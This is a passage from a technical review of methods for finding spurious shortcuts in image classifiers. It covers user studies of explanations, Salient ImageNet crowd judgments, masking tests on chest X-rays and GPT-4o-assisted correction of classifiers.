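| Color | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the grid and the counterfactual images did not differ significantly. The counterfactual images were clearly better for color, the cue most like a real shortcut. They were worse for the background because it changed slightly as the animals changed, about a tenth as much as the animals' color, and 12 participants took this as a sign that the model used the background.

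People who saw concepts did much worse than guessing. About four in five called the background relevant, and two in three called color irrelevant. Many expected the program to highlight all of a relevant feature and nothing else. When the highlighting covered the whole animal, they couldn't tell whether the color, the shape or the legs mattered. Saliency maps have the same weakness when a cue overlaps the object, and the researchers designed their animals partly to challenge such maps. Maps would probably have done badly here too, but we can infer little from that about how well they help people spot a tag in the corner of a photograph.

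The grid has its own weakness, because people look for rules without exceptions. One participant reasoned that color couldn't be relevant because both kinds of animal came in blue, and most people who reasoned this way missed the color cue. Someone using the same reasoning would conclude that a horse classifier doesn't rely on a tag if only a fifth of the horses have it.

### Concepts and the people who judge them

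A concept can be easier to recognize when the cue is a separate object. Concept relevance propagation, which revealed the watermark behind the "safe" class in ImageNet, builds on LRP. Ordinary LRP produces one map for the whole prediction. The newer method passes the relevance back through one filter of the network at a time, producing a separate map for each filter, and adds example pictures in which that filter mattered most. If all the examples have Chinese characters across the middle, the viewer learns what the cue is as well as where it is.

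The method's user study is often cited in its favor, but part of the study's evidence is about ordinary saliency maps, where Grad-CAM helped people and Integrated Gradients did not. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) lists the study among four that found concept explanations help people detect biases. Two of the others support this only weakly. Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps, and in the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, only the warned participants rated the shortcut model below neutral when they saw concept scores.

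Müller and Klausing then tested whether people object when example pictures show that an AI relied on something irrelevant. Their 59 participants saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Next to each photograph were five others that supposedly activated the AI similarly. The AI had presumably used distance if all five showed a person close to the tracks, and the background if all five had the same one. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

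| Feature | Average rating if all five examples match the photograph | Average rating if only two or three match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher for using the three relevant features. They should have rated it lower for using the background, but the difference in the last row is not significant and is in the wrong direction. For 40 of the 59 participants, the two ratings differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred a constant background, and five preferred a varied one. When the examples varied in distance, the most important feature, people gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

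Everyone had learned from an instruction video that examples can be too similar to the photograph, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI will recognize other scenes, so missing information doesn't fully explain the indifference. But even in the "varied" condition, two or three of the five backgrounds matched, which made the contrast easy to overlook. The ratings don't show whether people missed the repetition or noticed it and didn't mind, and either would be a problem for an audit.

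### Asking a crowd about recurring features

Workers who saw one feature at a time and answered a direct question about it found far more. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, wanted to find spurious cues in ImageNet without having to guess them first. They used the network's neural features, the 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the class scores. For class $i$, they measured the importance of feature $j$ as

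$$\bar{r}_j(i) \, w_{ij}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's average value over the pictures that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class score. They kept the five most important features for each of 232 classes.

That gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five pictures in which the feature was strongest, with heatmaps showing where the feature responded. They also saw versions of the pictures that a program had altered to strengthen the feature. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered picture showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers then decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background.

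By majority vote, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, affecting 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. In a second round, workers compared the strongest and weakest of 65 pictures for each spurious feature. They agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing for 95% of the features, so a judgment based on five pictures can apply to many more.

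The features came from a network trained to resist deliberately altered pictures, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognize. To learn whether an ordinary network relies on the same cues, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much its accuracy fell. They used noise rather than black patches because an ordinary network has never encountered such patches in training. The most striking case was the class "drake", a male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a region of the bird itself lowered it by at most 4.6. An engineer who examined only the network's errors on the original pictures would have seen very few drakes, because it recognized 95.4% of them.

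Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the judgments from 232 classes to all 1,000. Workers called 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, and 357 classes had at least one. The original 232 classes might have been unusual because they included those on which models do best and worst, but the rate of spurious features was similar in the rest (12%, against 14% in the original classes). A feature can also be spurious for one class and essential for another. One that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for "alpine ibex" and "ski" but essential for "volcano".

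In their later comparison of 42 models, the kind of hardening used to obtain the features made networks of this design more sensitive to spurious cues. The list may therefore contain cues that an ordinary network barely uses, which is a reason not to skip the noise test.

The crowd had an easier job than an engineer looking through saliency maps, because a program had already isolated each feature and collected its best examples, and the workers judged whether it was part of the object. This plausibly works better than showing people single maps, but neither study compared the two. It also takes a lot of labor, with 25,000 judgments for the 5,000 features before any checking. The researchers warn that the method may fail for cues that heatmaps can't show, such as a person's gender.

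### Summaries of many maps

Other methods keep the saliency maps but spare people from reading them one by one. SpRAy was an early example, but because it groups maps by position, it can scatter a watermark that moves around over several groups. The ranking of named image parts by Hinns and Martens, which they call a Segment Attribution Table, avoids this. For a part that covers the set of pixels $M$, the score is the absolute value of the average importance,

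$$\left| \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} A_p \right|$$

where $A_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$. Because the absolute value comes last, positive and negative pixels within a part cancel out, and a part with a consistent influence outranks one full of noise.

In one table from the horse and zebra experiment, the planted watermark had the highest average score (0.0135), followed by the mane (0.0051).

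Whether a rare cue stands out depends on how the scores are averaged. Hinns and Martens offer two averages, one that counts only the pictures in which a part appears and one that counts a missing part as zero. If only 20% of the pictures had a watermark, the second would reduce its score to 0.2 × 0.0135 = 0.0027, below that of a mane that appears in every picture. The watermark would still be in the table, but no longer at the top. Nobody has tested whether people who read such a table notice the watermark. A row labelled "watermark" should be hard to misread, if somebody listed the watermark as a part.

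The audit that compares the region rankings of three networks doesn't need names for the parts. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call it OSCAR. Let $R_T$ be the ranking for the network under test, $R_B$ for the one trained on balanced data, and $R_A$ for the one that predicts a sensitive attribute, in these experiments sex. OSCAR removes from $R_T$ and $R_A$ whatever a straight-line fit to $R_B$ can predict, and correlates the remainders:

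$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(R_T - \hat{R}_T(R_B), \; R_A - \hat{R}_A(R_B)\big)$$

A high value means that the tested network departs from the balanced one in the same regions that reveal a person's sex.

The researchers trained networks on data in which sex almost perfectly predicted the label. $\rho$ was between 0.85 and 0.97 for blond hair in portraits, and between 0.76 and 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. As they added counterexamples to the training data, $\rho$ fell toward zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits. $\rho$ was also stable when they retrained the portrait networks from different random starting points, whereas single saliency maps usually change.

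No people took part, and it is unclear how much the correlation adds to breaking down accuracy by sex, which anyone with the sex labels can do. That simpler check would already raise concern about one of the portrait networks, whose accuracy in the worst group was only 20.8%. OSCAR also shows where the shortcut is. When Achara and colleagues used its region scores to weaken the shortcut regions inside that network, accuracy in the worst group rose to 74.8%, while randomly shifted scores left it at 21.1% on average. For chest X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other became slightly worse, possibly because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the whole image.

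### Looking for the cue in the training pictures

All of these summaries depend on maps of pictures that contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) starts from a picture without it. The researchers added a red square to the training pictures of sheep, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, and tested it on pictures without the square. The network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't help explain the error.

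Their method first searches for the training pictures that influenced the prediction most. For a training picture $x$ and a test picture $x'$, it computes how each would change the network's weights $\theta$ in a training step, and measures how well the two changes agree:

$$s = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x), \; \nabla_\theta L(x')\big)$$

Here $L$ is the network's error on a picture. A high $s$ means that a training step on $x$ would also reduce the error on $x'$. The method then takes the gradient of $s$ with respect to the training picture's pixels, which gives a saliency map of that picture instead of the test picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

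This method addresses one of the main reasons maps miss a shortcut, which is that the inspected pictures don't contain the cue. But the evidence for the comparison with Grad-CAM is thin, because it rests on an illustrated example. Birchfield's Grad-CAM maps usually peaked in the empty corner where a white square had been during training, so Grad-CAM may not always fail this way. Bacha and George did not test the method with people either. An engineer who opened a few training pictures of sheep would have seen the red square without any map, so the method would be more useful for a cue that is rare or looks harmless. It shows only which training pictures mattered, and the viewer still has to decide whether they mattered for a bad reason.

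### Covering the relevant part of the image

An intervention test normally requires the tester to suspect a particular cue, but for a masking test, the tester only has to know where the legitimate evidence is. The tester removes that part of the image and checks whether the model still works. If a network can diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray with the lungs removed, it must be using some other cue, even if the tester doesn't know which one.

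In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays to study the detection of five conditions. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images that showed only the lungs. The outline of a mask can reveal the shape of the lungs, so they also made versions with rectangular masks. Even networks trained and tested with the rectangle around the lungs blacked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Pneumonia was the hardest to detect, and a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for it.

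These networks show that the rest of the image contains usable information, but not that an ordinary network uses it. A better test is to give masked images to the network trained on full ones. For all five conditions, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. The unfamiliar masks could explain part of that difference. Some conditions are also partly visible outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart or fluid, which can collect at the edges.

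To check what a person could diagnose from masked images, the researchers gave a radiology resident with five years of experience 75 X-rays with different masks. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found only two, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs. However, the study tested only one person, on diagnosis, and did not test whether masked images help people get better at spotting a shortcut.

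The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Without the disc, the networks were close to guessing, as they should be. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two classes, a network trained on discs alone separated the classes perfectly. It had evidently learned to use the size of that area, even though disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A masking test can't find such a cue because the cue lies inside the region that is supposed to matter. A saliency map can't find it either, because the map correctly highlights the disc.

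### Naming a cue and then testing it

Large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can replace the person who reads the maps. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues have an expert write one description per class of what a classifier should look for. A program computes a saliency map for each selected training picture and groups the important pixels into a few clusters by position. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o then describes what each cluster covers and labels it relevant or irrelevant to the class.

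The verdicts are used to correct the classifier. Let $A_p$ be 1 for a pixel in a cluster judged irrelevant and 0 for all others. Further training adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_p \left( A_p \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$. The penalty grows if the output is sensitive to the marked pixels, so the classifier learns to ignore them. In one test, every picture of a handwritten digit had a gray patch in a corner, and the shade of the patch gave away the digit. The published example shows GPT-4o picking out the patch, and after the correction the importance lay almost entirely on the digit. Another example is a hospital tag on knee X-rays, close to the case that Adebayo and colleagues imagined for their engineer. Koebler and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced reliance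 on spurious cues in both artificial and real images.

GPT-4o has two advantages over the participants in the blinded study. It can check hundreds of maps without getting tired, and it is told to assess every cluster, which works much like a warning. But it still depends on the map. If the map is a blur across the whole picture, there is no cluster to flag, and a false alarm could lead GPT-4o to mark a region that the classifier was handling properly. GPT-4o also judges only whether a region is relevant, and doesn't intervene on the region to test whether the classifier relies on it.

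Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, came closer to combining the two steps. They replaced the last layer of an ImageNet network with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Crowd workers then saw pictures from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They said whether the pictures had a pattern in common, described it in their own words, and judged whether it was part of each object or its surroundings. Using two classes matters because pictures from a single class have many things in common, most of them unrelated to the feature.

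Unlike participants in most studies, these workers had to name the cue themselves. They named patterns such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". The researchers then edited the patterns into other pictures, and the network changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". They report that such edits worked consistently, but for images they give only examples and no success rate.

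Simplifying a classifier's last layer did help reveal a shortcut in text. Developers had adjusted a toxic-comment classifier so that it would not treat the names of religious and other groups as signs of toxicity, but it treated them as signs of harmlessness instead. With the simplified layer, adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments flipped the answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time. The original classifier, with its full last layer, also gave that answer for 62.2% of the same comments, so the shortcut was not just a product of the simplification. The same check matters for images, where the edits changed the full network's answer only in some cases.

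The smaller last layer also made the network easier to predict. In another experiment, workers saw five of the features used for an unnamed class and picked which of three pictures the network would score highest for it. They were right 63.0% of the time with the simplified network and 35.6% with the original, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Wong and colleagues did not compare their approach with saliency maps of whole predictions, and people still had to make the edits by hand. A program such as Hide and Seek could automate the test by hiding the cue instead, if someone can put the cue into words.
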